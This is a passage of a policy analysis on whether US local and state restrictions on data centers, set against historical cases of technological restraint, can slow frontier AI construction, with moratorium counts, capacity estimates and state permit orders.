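New York banned fracking while drilling went ahead in neighboring Pennsylvania. The ban was a political decision, but it cost less because average gas prices had fallen from nearly $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to less than $3 in 2015, and because Pennsylvania had the richer part of the shale. Harsanyi (2026), in *Luddites Are Winning the Data Center Debate*, compares the ban with New York's one-year pause on large data centers and notes that the fracking ban also began as a moratorium. Harsanyi expects the data center policy to backfire. The comparison suggests that a temporary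 pause can become permanent while the industry expands in another state.

### The conditions for lasting restraint

Grace's argument needs an explanation of why restraint lasted in some places and faded in others. Five conditions appear to matter, and frontier AI meets only some of them.

| Technology | Few producers | Visible sites | Weak commercial return | No decisive advantage for rivals | Willing national government |
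|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, Cambridge | At first | Yes | No | Doubtful | No, for companies |
| Nuclear power, United States | Yes | Yes | From the 1970s | Yes | Partly |
| Supersonic airliner, United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Modified crops, Europe | Yes | Yes | For many farmers | Yes | In most countries |
| Fracking, New York | No | Yes | At 2015 prices | Yes | No, but the state was |
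| Frontier AI | Yes | Mostly | Disputed | Disputed | Not in the United States now |

Every case involved a visible site, so visibility can't explain why the Cambridge moratorium was so brief, but it does help opposition start. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes Minnesota farmers who saw no benefit in the high-voltage lines crossing their land and delayed them for years, eventually by toppling towers. A gigawatt data center is as easy to find as those lines, while algorithmic progress is much harder to see.

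Frontier AI should be easier to restrict than gas drilling in Pennsylvania was, because far fewer companies produce it. That advantage can disappear once a model exists. Barnett and colleagues cite the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, would be about as hard to recall as that software. Restricting the training of a new model is more like restricting a reactor, because training and reactors both need a large, expensive site.

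The biggest difference between frontier AI and the technologies that people gave up is commercial return. Weak or falling returns helped in all four cases where restraint lasted, and in Cambridge the research's best-known opponent became a supporter because of the promise of money. Investors are putting trillions of dollars into AI, but if the profits don't arrive, AI could resemble nuclear power in the 1970s.

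A willing national government helped, but New York did not need one because it had enough power over drilling to act alone. No American state has comparable power over AI models, and the Trump administration has rejected a slowdown.

In all four lasting cases, people still got most of what the technology would have given them. New Yorkers burned gas from Pennsylvania, Americans flew on slower jets, and European farmers fed their animals imported soy. Residents of a county that refuses a data center can likewise keep using AI that runs elsewhere. This makes a local ban easy to sustain but limits its effect on the technology.

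Five cases are too few to show which of these conditions matter most, and they are not a random sample. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* catalogs cases of apparent restraint, but AI Impacts has investigated only three of them, including nuclear power. The catalog lists modified crops and fracking only as plausible cases. Barnett and colleagues instead collect failures of restraint. Neither collection shows how often restraint works.

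### Whether AI is different

The strongest reply to Grace is that none of these technologies, including genetically modified maize, promised a general economic and military advantage. Barnett and colleagues say AI should instead be compared to nuclear weapons, which have no substitute and which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. They add that Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad.

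The reply counts against all five cases above, but the history of nuclear weapons also partly supports Grace. Eighty years after the first bomb, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and Grace counts non-proliferation among the world's more impressive acts of coordination. The great powers built the bomb themselves but helped keep it from most other countries. That precedent gives more hope of limiting who develops the most dangerous AI systems than of preventing everyone from developing them.

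Drago objects that the reply can't be proved wrong. If people restrain a technology, a determinist can always say that its advantage wasn't decisive. One way to avoid this problem is to look at what people believed before they knew the result. Supporters of the American supersonic airliner mistakenly feared losing aviation to Europe. Officials who expect AI to decide the contest between nations might be mistaken too, although AI has far more uses than a fast airliner.

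Grace's own answer is that a dangerous technology may be no prize. Grace illustrates this with a game between two players who each hold ten units of wealth. Building AI costs one unit. If only one player builds, that player takes the other's ten. But if anyone builds, there is some chance that both lose everything. With that chance at 50%, the average results are:

| | Other player builds | Other player holds back |
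|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other. With the same payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of catastrophe is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. In between, the best choice depends on what the other player will do. Grace reports that the median machine learning researcher surveyed put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. At that level the game is an ordinary arms race, which supports Barnett and colleagues' argument.

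The numbers are arbitrary, however, and Grace says human extinction would be far worse than this game assumes. If each player loses 100 units in a catastrophe instead of ten, the 45% threshold drops to about 8%. The 90% threshold stays the same, because a player who holds back while the other builds runs the same risk of catastrophe and gives up the chance to win. A worse catastrophe therefore strengthens the case for stopping together but not for stopping alone.

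## City and county limits on data centers and how much building they have stopped

American cities and counties have begun to test premise 2, that if one place forbids something, another will host it. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, counts 603 restrictions that local governments in 445 counties had adopted by October 2026, 534 of them in 2026. That November, voters decided against development on all 42 local ballot questions about data centers. But the restrictions have stopped much less construction than one would expect from their number.

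### Why the counts differ

Other counts are much lower. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports more than 300 local moratoriums at the end of October. In August, the National League of Cities found that 76 local governments had attempted a moratorium or ban, most of them successfully, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The database that Hunter describes lists 126 moratoriums.

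The totals differ partly because the League counts governments, while Miklian counts legal instruments, such as ordinances and resolutions. A town that replaces one moratorium with another can therefore appear twice in Miklian's count, which also includes some restrictions that are not moratoriums.

The date of a count also matters because the number of bans and moratoriums rose so quickly. A chart in Davis and Olson's article shows 173 new moratoriums in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025. Chang (2026) reported more than 300 bans and moratoriums at the end of June in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, so that figure was probably out of date by October.

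Some counts also rest on more thorough searches than others. The chart and Miklian's count both draw on a dataset by Michael Bommarito, *Moratorium Nation* (2026). According to its documentation, *Methodology*, AI agents searched municipal websites, meeting minutes and news archives in all 50 states, then language models sorted the documents and people reviewed the results. In April the dataset listed 222 moratoriums, but the list included moratoriums on solar farms, wind farms, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining, and 24 entries were only pending or proposed. Miklian started from a later version with 685 entries and kept those that named data centers, had a usable date and were no longer pending.

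The League's list is far from complete. Georgia Tech researchers found almost 40 local moratoriums in Georgia alone, according to Route Fifty. Bommarito's dataset also has gaps, because small townships often don't put their minutes online. It may also contain errors, since its compilers marked 234 of Miklian's 603 entries as still needing a check against the sources. The true total could be higher or lower than 603.

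None of these counts measures how much land is closed to data centers. Miklian's 445 counties are about one in seven of all American counties, and in many of them only one city or township has acted. Restrictions are more common where developers have projects. Of the 703 counties with recorded projects, 189, or 27%, had at least one restriction. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

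### When and where local governments act

Miklian, a researcher at the University of Oslo, assembled a list of 2,191 data center projects from four public sources, including federal air-permit records, and matched them to the restrictions by county. Of the 445 counties with a restriction, 256, or 57.5%, had no data center project on record. Another 147 had at least one by the month of their first restriction. In the rest, the first project came later or the dates were unclear.

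Miklian interprets the restrictions in counties without a project mainly as preparation. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), by Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local opposition, also describes officials pausing applications before any arrive, to give themselves time to write rules on land use, water and electricity. Some of these counties may have been reacting to a project that was not yet public, because developers often choose sites and negotiate with officials in confidence.

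Where a developer had announced a project, local governments usually acted quickly or not at all. Miklian found 33 first restrictions in the month of the announcement or the five months after it, nine in the next six months, and twelve in the year after that. First restrictions were otherwise rare, with about one county in a thousand adopting one in an average month. In the first six months after an announcement, the monthly rate was higher by 1.76 percentage points, or almost 18 counties in a thousand.

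Local governments may also learn from one another. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio reported that Linn County had paused new data center applications. Seven weeks later, the city council in Waterloo, in another Iowa county, also adopted a pause. Residents there had pressed for one after learning that the city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar. Miklian tested whether restrictions spread between counties where the same opposition groups work, but had too few cases to reach a conclusion.

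In counties with at least three local news outlets, journalists had covered 60% of projects by the time the projects first appeared in Miklian's records, compared with 40% in counties with fewer outlets. Coverage gave residents a chance to learn about a project and attend a hearing, but it didn't clearly lead to more restrictions. Counties with and without coverage adopted restrictions at about the same rate over the next five months.

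### Whether early restrictions stop construction

To measure the effect on building, Miklian examined the 898 projects with a known county and announcement month. For 110 of them, a local government in the county had adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. By October 2026, developers had started building 16% of those 110 projects and 47% of the others.

Much of this gap comes from timing. Developers announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, so those projects had ten months at most to break ground, while many of the other projects had longer. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their size, the gap shrank to 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.8 points fewer starts to 2.0 points more. The interval includes zero, so early restrictions may have had no effect. Applied to the 110 projects, the central estimate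 means about nine fewer had started than would otherwise be expected.

| Projects | Number | Started by October 2026 | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early restriction | 788 | 370 (47%) | Comparison group |
| Early restriction, all | 110 | 18 (16%) | 7.9 points fewer |
| Early restriction, opposition recorded before the vote | 71 | 17 (24%) | 1.4 points fewer |
| Early restriction, no opposition recorded before the vote | 39 | 1 (3%) | 20.2 points fewer |

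Miklian found that early restrictions worked better where residents had not organized before the vote. Miklian had expected the opposite. The gap was about 20 points where no opposition had been recorded beforehand and close to zero where some had. The difference between these two groups is unlikely to be chance alone, since its interval runs from 6.7 to 31.1 points.

Protest may still be useful. Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something concrete to organize against, but also exempts the project from a moratorium that covers only new applications. If so, visible opposition is partly a sign that a project is well advanced. A council that acts before anyone protests may be able to intervene at an earlier stage.

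The records may also miss some opposition, because counties with none recorded tended to have less local media. With only 39 projects in this group, a few unreported construction starts would change the result considerably.

Cancellations show the same pattern as construction starts but are no easier to interpret. Developers had cancelled 24 of the 110 projects under early restrictions, or 22%, and 71 of the other 788, or 9%. In ten of the 24 cases, the developer cancelled before the local government acted. In six, both happened in the same month, and the restriction came first in only eight. A restriction can't have caused a cancellation that came before it, although public anger may have caused both. Trouble with financing or a grid connection can also end a project before a council votes.

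Matching projects to restrictions by county is another problem, because a city's ordinance doesn't apply elsewhere in the county. Miklian counts some projects as restricted that were not. Independence, Missouri, paused new applications but expressly exempted a Nebius data center that was already under review. Leaving that project out widens the adjusted gap to 8.8 points, though the interval still includes zero. Such mistakes probably make restrictions look less effective than they are.

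Miklian says, with qualifications, that citizens can stop a data center, and advises them to act within six months. The advice fits what is known about permits and vested rights, but the construction data don't yet confirm it because only 15 of the restricted projects had a full year of records. The study also doesn't follow developers to their next site, so a project that one county stopped may now be under construction in another.

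### How much capacity the restrictions delay

A count of projects gives a small data center the same weight as a gigawatt campus. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, instead estimated the capacity at stake by checking projects one at a time. In October its analyst Maya Barkin found about 21 GW of planned capacity in areas with moratoriums and judged that only about 2.3 GW, in three projects, was likely to be delayed. These figures, taken from Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, leave out a statewide permit freeze in Texas.

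The delayed capacity is about 11% of what was planned in the restricted areas. It equals about 6% of the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expected to come online in 2027, though some of the delayed projects may have been due in other years. (The 50 GW that Davis and Olson cite for 2027 is the firm's global forecast.) An earlier estimate, from September, was lower, at 1.5 GW out of roughly 20 GW. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen maintain in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (2026) that the broad conclusion has held up.

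Delaying 2.3 GW of data center capacity matters to the companies involved. That amount is about twice the capacity of Amazon's site in Indiana and more than all the capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025. But a delayed site can still open, and the industry is adding many times that amount.

The share is so small partly because developers began most of the projects due to open in 2027 before the restrictions arrived. Barkin and colleagues expect 33.8 GW to open that year in the 20 states with the most new capacity, and about three-quarters of it was under construction by November.

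SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells its *Datacenter Industry Model*, which tracks more than 5,000 sites, to large cloud companies, chip vendors and investors. Many of these customers profit from the construction boom and would like to hear that it is safe, but they also lose money if a forecast is wrong, which gives the firm a reason to be accurate. Barkin and colleagues don't dismiss every restriction, and they call the Texas freeze the biggest risk to their forecast. The more practical problem is that outsiders can't easily check the judgments behind the 2.3 GW figure, because the underlying data are for sale.

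### Wrong site, wrong permit, wrong time

A project can avoid a local restriction if the restriction doesn't apply to the site, doesn't cover the permit the developer still needs, or expires before the developer needs that permit.

A city's refusal may not stop a data center when other authorities can approve it. In August 2025, after weeks of public pressure over water, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted 7–0 to reject Project Blue, a data center with links to Amazon. The developer then advanced the project through the county and won a state utility approval, according to State of AI's *AI Infrastructure Is Becoming Local Politics*.

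A developer facing a city moratorium may also need to move only a few miles to reach land under different rules. Miklian's records match the 110 restricted projects with local rules in their counties, for a total of 175 pairings. Cities wrote the rule in 80 of those pairings, counties in only 39, and townships, towns and villages in most of the rest.

On March 3, 2026, after a public hearing, the city council of Birmingham, Alabama, unanimously approved a 180-day pause on applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. Residents and environmental advocates had asked for a pause, saying that data centers were noisy, made heavy demands on utilities and would bring little benefit. The council kept the old rules for two projects already in permitting, an expansion by the company DC Blox and what Nebius calls an AI Factory.

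Miklian points out that the vote helped some Birmingham residents more than others. It gave those who wanted a say in where future data centers could go half a year to press for one, but it didn't help those who wanted to stop DC Blox or Nebius, because both projects could proceed. In June, Charlotte, North Carolina, similarly adopted a 150-day moratorium that doesn't affect existing projects.

Exempting such projects lowers the risk of a lawsuit over vested rights. A moratorium that covers pending applications, as Oldham County's draft does, applies to projects that are further along but carries more legal risk.

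A moratorium that covers the right site and the right permit can still fail to delay a project because of timing. If a county stops accepting applications for 180 days, a developer who was ready to apply on the first day loses six months, but one who planned to apply in a year, after buying land and arranging a power supply, loses no time. Barkin and colleagues found that most of the capacity in restricted areas either already had legal protection or didn't need the affected approval until after the pause expired.

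Local governments can close some of these gaps by adopting the same rules as neighboring towns, extending a moratorium or replacing it with a permanent limit. By October, 46 of the 603 restrictions were extensions, 19 had expired and six had been withdrawn. A town that wants to keep data centers out for good eventually has to write a lasting rule and defend it. The League knew of only three permanent bans in August.

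### Why the dollar totals look much larger

Data Center Watch reports far more disruption than SemiAnalysis does. It found that local opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). These made up more than half of the large developments the group began tracking that quarter. In the first quarter it counted 75 projects worth about $130 billion. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, and sells its quarterly report, so it has commercial interests, as SemiAnalysis does.

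The two sets of figures don't necessarily conflict. SemiAnalysis estimated how much capacity local moratoriums were likely to delay. Data Center Watch counts projects that met any kind of local opposition, including lawsuits, petitions and rejected rezonings, which can stop a project even where there is no moratorium.

But "blocked or delayed" is a poor measure of lost capacity because it combines abandoned projects with projects that may open a few months late. If a developer finds another site, the original project still counts as blocked even though the country has lost no capacity. Tucson's vote would at first count as a victory for opponents, but the developer didn't give up.

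The dollar values also depend on what developers announce, and many announced projects have no financing and no equipment on order. Some would not have gone ahead even without local opposition. In June, SemiAnalysis criticized claims that half of the data centers due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation, arguing that their sources "take announcements at face value". Over the previous six months, its own forecast for North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites whose owners rent out space. This is useful evidence about the first half of the year, but it came too early to reflect most of the restrictions adopted in June and afterward.

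Opposition is also hard to separate from the other causes of data center delays. In February, before most of the moratoriums, the data firm Sightline Climate estimated that as many as half of the world's projects due in 2026 could be late. Up to 11 GW of the capacity due that year had no sign of construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists shortages of power and grid equipment among the causes, along with community opposition. Any count of delayed projects that faced opposition will therefore include some that would have been late anyway.

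Davis and Olson report that local opposition, permitting obstacles and trouble with the power supply have delayed Project Jupiter, a $165 billion development in New Mexico, and that Oracle took steps to protect itself from the cost. Nobody can say how many months each cause added. The project's announced value exceeds the total Data Center Watch counted in the first quarter, so a dollar total can depend heavily on one site.

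Amazon's site in Indiana cost about $35 billion for 1.1 GW, including chips. At that price, $68 billion would pay for roughly 2 GW. If developers' announced values leave out chips, which are usually the largest expense, the same sum would represent much more capacity. That larger figure would still be an upper limit on what opponents had stopped, because many of the projects are only delayed.

### Projects that developers never propose

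SemiAnalysis and Data Center Watch both start from announced projects, so they would miss a developer who saw a county's moratorium and went elsewhere without announcing a project there. Such deterrence may be the main effect of the restrictions in the 256 counties with no recorded project. Miklian argues that these counties warn companies that building there will be harder.

Companies also have difficulty bargaining away a warning of this kind. Developers traditionally win tax breaks and quick approvals from officials who want the investment by threatening to build elsewhere, but that threat doesn't work on residents who want the data center to go elsewhere. Data centers bring few permanent jobs, so a county often loses less by refusing one than by refusing a factory.

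Deterring developers from building in one place reduces the national supply of computing power only if they run short of other places to build. Some analysts expect local decisions to cause such a shortage eventually. Fortune (2026) reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley regards the accumulation of local decisions as the real constraint on construction and doesn't expect a nationwide moratorium.

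This view is compatible with SemiAnalysis's small estimate for the present. Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so a site due to open in 2027 was often past its zoning hearing before the wave of restrictions in mid-2026. Most of these projects didn't have to move to another county, because local governments never stopped them. Their progress mainly shows that the restrictions came too late to affect them, so it is weak evidence for premise 2.

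Projects that don't yet have permits will be a better test of local limits. By October 2026, 514 of the 703 counties with a recorded data center project still had no recorded restriction, so developers had many other places to try. But not all of those counties have enough spare power for a gigawatt site, and a developer who must wait years for a grid connection may gain little from easy local approval.

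## What changes when whole states restrict data centers

The economics writer Noah Smith argued for premise 2 in *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* (Noahpinion, August 2026). He said that a few state bans wouldn't affect AI progress, because data centers in Texas can do the same work as those in New York. States like New York have often turned away new physical industries, which then went to states like Texas.

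But Texas had just begun a pause of its own, and Smith qualified the argument in the same article. If almost all states banned data centers, or the federal government stepped in, he expected serious damage to the American economy, which depends on the construction boom for much of its growth. He also thinks that in the long run society should limit the resources AI uses, so that its owners can't outbid everyone else for energy.

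That leaves a wide gap between "a few" states and "almost all". The threshold depends partly on what the states have restricted, and so far their restrictions are much weaker than a ban.

### What the states have done

| State | What the governor ordered in 2026 | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| New York | From July 14, no discretionary state environmental permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more | Until the state finishes a study, which the governor expects to take about a year |
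| Texas | From August 3, no grid connections for data centers | Until the state finishes an audit |
| Texas | From September 21, no state air or stormwater permits for data centers | Ended in mid-November |
| Oregon | From September 8, no new use of state land for data centers | Until July 1, 2027, unless the state acts sooner |
| Oregon | From October 9, no air or water-discharge permits for data centers | Until July 1, 2027 |
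| Pennsylvania | From August 18, conditions on state permits for sites above 25 megawatts | Until a governor changes the order |

Maine would have gone further, but its governor vetoed the bill.

In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul paused only discretionary permits, which officials can refuse on their own judgment. A project that needs only ministerial decisions, such as a registration or coverage under an existing general permit, can still go ahead, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Hochul also did not pause local permits, and she exempted data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed deadline, and the "one year" in most descriptions is Hochul's estimate.

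By May 2026, nearly 12 GW of data centers were waiting to connect to New York's grid, and more than 8 GW of that had joined the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Pausing permits may hold up less computing power than these figures suggest, because a project can join the queue long before it is built. In Pennsylvania, press reports described more than 100 proposed data centers when developers had applied for state environmental permits for only 20.

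Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, set conditions on data centers instead of pausing them. POWER Magazine reports that he acted by executive order after the state House passed his GRID standards as a bill and the Senate wouldn't vote on it. Under the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026), a developer who signs a binding agreement to follow the standards gets each permit when it is ready. A developer who won't sign can still apply, but the state won't start its review until the project has its local approvals and any water permits it needs, and won't issue any permit until it has reviewed all the project's permit applications. Shapiro also removed data centers from the state's fast-track program. Developers can still build under these rules, but they face higher costs or a slower process.

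The Oregon Governor's Office acknowledged that the state lacked authority to impose a statewide moratorium on data centers, so Governor Tina Kotek turned to approvals that state agencies already control. She first paused leases, easements and sales of state property, according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*. Local officials expected this to make little difference in eastern Oregon, where Amazon has built heavily, according to OPB's *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026). A developer with private land didn't need state land. A month later, Kotek also froze air and water-discharge permits, which are much harder to do without. She wants the legislature to pass a full moratorium in 2027, according to Willamette Week's *Kotek Pauses All Consideration of State Land for Data Centers* (2026).

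### Texas pauses, then reopens

In November 2025, Texas Governor Greg Abbott called the state the "epicenter of AI development" and joined Google to announce a $40 billion investment. Nine months later, he blamed data center companies for moving into communities without first winning their support, according to Axios' *Data centers "dug their own grave," says Texas Gov. Greg Abbott*.

On August 3 Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center that wanted a grid connection (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). No data center could get approval to connect until they finished the audits. Developers who failed to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community risked losing grid access altogether (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection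 Queue*). ERCOT had already planned to audit several of the proposals. The order changed the timetable and added requirements, and the state then expected to audit up to 300 projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*).

The threat seems to have persuaded developers to provide information. In August, Abbott complained that fewer than 10% of data center companies had answered an earlier state request about their future power demand. By early November, ERCOT had answers about community impact from 93% of 465 projects. The requests differed, so the comparison is loose, but developers clearly took the second more seriously.

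Abbott's September order to stop environmental permits was harder to enforce. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that the campaign groups FracTracker Alliance and Public Citizen found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. The state environmental agency said it had suspended those permits. It then shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper.

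This freeze lasted less than eight weeks. On November 13, ten days after Abbott lost his bid for re-election, his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and the agency resumed reviewing permits. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT will present its full findings on December 10 and that the utility commission will discuss them a week later. Abbott had tied the August hold on grid connections to the audit itself, and the November notice resumed only environmental permitting.

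The reopening may not last either. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to keep data center approvals paused until legislators pass new laws. They meet from January 12 to May 31, 2027, and already have before them a bill on data centers and water, described in The Gilmer Mirror's *Senator Charles Perry Files Legislation to Protect Texas Water Resources and Communities* (2026). Developers therefore have about two months to get state permits from the outgoing administration. Those with finished applications have good reason to hurry, because Hinojosa would find it easier to delay an application than to revoke a permit.

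### How much 2028 construction is exposed

Foley & Lardner's *New York’s AI Data Center Moratorium* expects the state's pause to have only a modest direct effect on national construction, because New York has not been among the busiest markets for the largest data centers. A pause in Texas could have a much larger effect. Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add 62.2 GW of data center capacity in 2028, with close to 30% of it, or about 18 GW, in Texas.

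The effect of a state's restrictions on data center capacity depends as much on the year the capacity is due as on the state. Most of the capacity due in 2028, unlike that due in 2027, is not yet under construction, and many of the projects that would supply it still need permits that a governor could withhold.

Barkin and colleagues published their forecast on November 1, two days before the midterm elections. They followed the 13 states with the largest planned additions for 2028, leaving out Virginia and Mississippi, which had no state elections that month. The 13 states account for 43.5 GW, or 70% of planned additions nationwide. Of the 20 major-party nominees for governor in these states, nine wanted a pause on new construction and 11 wanted conditions. Each group was about evenly divided between the parties.

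If a candidate who favored a pause had won in every state where one was running, those states would have held roughly 30 GW of the data center capacity planned for 2028. If the less restrictive candidate had won every race, the figure would still have been 5.7 GW, mainly because both candidates in Ohio and Oregon favored a pause.

Hinojosa's victory added Texas to the states whose governors favor a pause. Its roughly 18 GW brings the total in those states from 5.7 GW to about 24 GW, even if the less restrictive candidate won every other race. That is nearly 40% of the capacity SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2028.

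The 24 GW is the total size of the projects in those states, but a pause would stop only those that still need an approval the state has stopped issuing. Some developers already have their permits, and others won't need them until the pause is over. A candidate who promises a pause may also impose only conditions once in office. For local moratoriums, SemiAnalysis's estimates imply that only 7.5% (in September) to 11% (in October) of exposed capacity was likely to be delayed. The same shares of 24 GW would be roughly 2 to 3 GW.

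The true share will probably be higher for states, because a state freeze affects projects earlier and a developer can't avoid it by moving across a city line. In Texas, where counties generally can't zone, state permits are also among the few approvals officials can withhold.

Even the projects that a pause stops may only be delayed. Suppose a new Texas pause runs from January to the end of the legislative session, about four months, and delays every Texas project due in 2028 by that long. If openings were spread evenly through the year, a third of the projects, or 6 GW, would open in 2029 instead. If the pause lasted eight months, until new laws took effect in late summer, the delayed capacity would be 12 GW. Both figures are too high, since many of the projects won't need a permit in those months, but they show why Barkin and colleagues called a prolonged Texas freeze the biggest risk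 to their forecast.

The forecast for 2028 is also much larger than the one for 2027, which was about 38 GW. If all 24 GW were delayed past 2028 and none of it moved elsewhere, the country would still add about as much capacity as in 2027. Construction would stop growing, which would be a big change for the industry, but developers would still have far more compute each year than the year before.

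### Where a stopped project can go

Brian Sampson, who leads a contractors' association in New York, told Construction Dive (2026) that the pause signals to businesses that they may be better off investing elsewhere. Sampson wanted the work, and his prediction fits Smith's account of how industries leave New York, but it isn't evidence that any project moved to another state.

Developers' choice of states has also narrowed. Foley & Lardner list Minnesota, Michigan, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, New Hampshire and Virginia among the states considering their own restrictions. A developer choosing a site now has to check the state's current rules and guess what they will be in two years.

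States that impose conditions remain open to data centers, though. Barkin and colleagues worry less about these states because a developer can meet the conditions by paying for a grid upgrade, changing the cooling design or negotiating with the community. Some companies already offer credits on household electricity bills, and Amazon and Google have started to drop the non-disclosure agreements that kept their projects secret. If most states follow Pennsylvania and few follow New York, developers will pay more but still have somewhere to build.

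The August order blocked only grid connections, so for seven weeks Texas developers could still plan their own on-site gas-fired power plants. The September order ended that option by stopping air permits. The state resumed reviewing air permits on November 13, so on-site power is again a possible way around the hold on connections.

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas has proposed a bill to reduce federal regulation of data centers that supply their own power. The bill would help where federal rules are the obstacle, but a state that refuses air permits, as Oregon now does, could still stop most gas-powered sites.

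In New York, developers can instead avoid the order by designing a project to need only ministerial permits or to use less than 50 megawatts. This could suit a smaller data center, but it is much less useful for a frontier developer whose largest sites use twenty times that much power.

Developers could build abroad, but other countries would have to build much faster to make up for a large American shortfall. SemiAnalysis expects about 50 GW of new capacity worldwide in 2027, with roughly 38 GW in the United States and about 12 GW in all other countries combined. If 24 GW of the American capacity moved abroad, those countries would have to build three times as much as expected.

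Building data centers abroad also carries security risks. Kevin Frazier warned that adversaries would target sites abroad, and attacks on data centers in the Gulf in 2026 supported his warning. An American developer would also need the federal government's cooperation, because it controls exports of advanced chips. The current administration might well cooperate, but a future one could refuse, so a developer that went abroad to avoid state restrictions would still face political risk.

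**Federal land.** A county generally can't zone federal land, so a data center there could avoid the kind of vote that stops projects elsewhere. But it would still need electricity. Grid power would have to come through the same utilities and grid operators that serve its neighbors, and gas turbines would usually require a state air permit. Building on federal land would therefore help a developer get around county opposition more than state opposition.

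### Who can override whom

Housing developers have often gotten around local opposition by appealing to the state. State legislators tend to favor growth more than town councils do, and many states have limited what towns can refuse. In Reason, Christian Britschgi doubts that data center developers can do the same. Governors who used to welcome the industry are now restricting it, as towns are.

West Virginia barred its counties and municipalities from limiting data centers, but Pennsylvania gave local governments more power over them. Governor Shapiro told the state's environmental agency not to issue permits for a large data center until the project has all its local zoning approvals, so a township that refuses a project can now hold up its state permits too.

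The small town of Umatilla, Oregon, is fighting the state because it wants data centers. It has more than 20 operating or under development, about a fifth of the state's total. In October 2026, five of its six council members voted to declare a state of emergency over the money the town could lose from Kotek's permit freeze. The resolution also authorized the city manager to seek a remedy in court. Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026) reports that this was apparently the first time a municipality had threatened legal action over a statewide permitting pause. City staff said that Umatilla's reserves were healthy but that the freeze could complicate a bond for a new police station.

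If Umatilla sues, a judge might ask how Kotek can stop issuing the permits that every large project needs when she has admitted that she can't impose a moratorium. The state could answer that it has only postponed decisions that belong to its own agencies. New York faces a similar question. Davis Wright Tremaine says a developer there might challenge the governor's power to suspend permits and the lack of formal rulemaking, among other points.

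Data centers have stronger support in Washington. President Trump said it was "a mistake" for Texas to refuse them and that the industry "could be bigger than oil". Britschgi cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996, in which Congress overrode some local zoning powers, as a precedent for federal intervention. Overcash (2026) argues in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that Trump already has the legal tools to override state moratoriums.

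A president would have difficulty overriding state restrictions on data centers without Congress. The president can tell federal agencies to issue their own permits faster, as Trump did in 2025, but most data centers need few federal permits. An executive order can't cancel a state law unless a federal statute gives the president that power. Congress could pass such a statute, because data centers are plainly part of interstate commerce. However, the Supreme Court has held that Congress can't order state officials to run a federal program. A law that told Texas to issue permits would probably fail, so Congress would have to override the state's rules or give the decision to a federal agency.

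Congress has just passed up one chance to override state restrictions. The permitting law that Trump signed on December 3 leaves most data center decisions to states and localities. To pass a stronger law, members would have to overrule their own governors on behalf of an industry that, according to Axios, Republican campaign officials have blamed for endangering a Senate seat in Ohio. Federal override remains possible, especially if a long freeze in a large state starts to hurt the economy, but developers can't count on it now.

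### How many states it would take

Substitution is more likely to fail when the restricting states hold a larger share of planned construction. If they hold a share *s* and all of it has to move, the other states must increase their own planned construction by a fraction *s*/(1 − *s*). That is an increase of about 11% if the restricting states hold a tenth of the total, and 100% if they hold half.

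| Where construction stops | Capacity planned for 2028 | Extra construction needed in the other states |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | About 18 GW | About 40% |
| Texas and the states where both candidates wanted a pause | About 24 GW | About 60% |
| Every state where a candidate wanted a pause | About 30 GW | About 90% |
| All 13 states that Barkin and colleagues followed | 43.5 GW | About 230% |

A halt in New York alone would have little effect on national construction, which supports Smith's original argument, but a halt in Texas would have a noticeable effect. The figures assume a complete halt, which no state has imposed, but they also understate how hard it would be to move construction elsewhere. The other states would have to build 40% more, on top of the growth of more than half that SemiAnalysis already expects in national construction that year.

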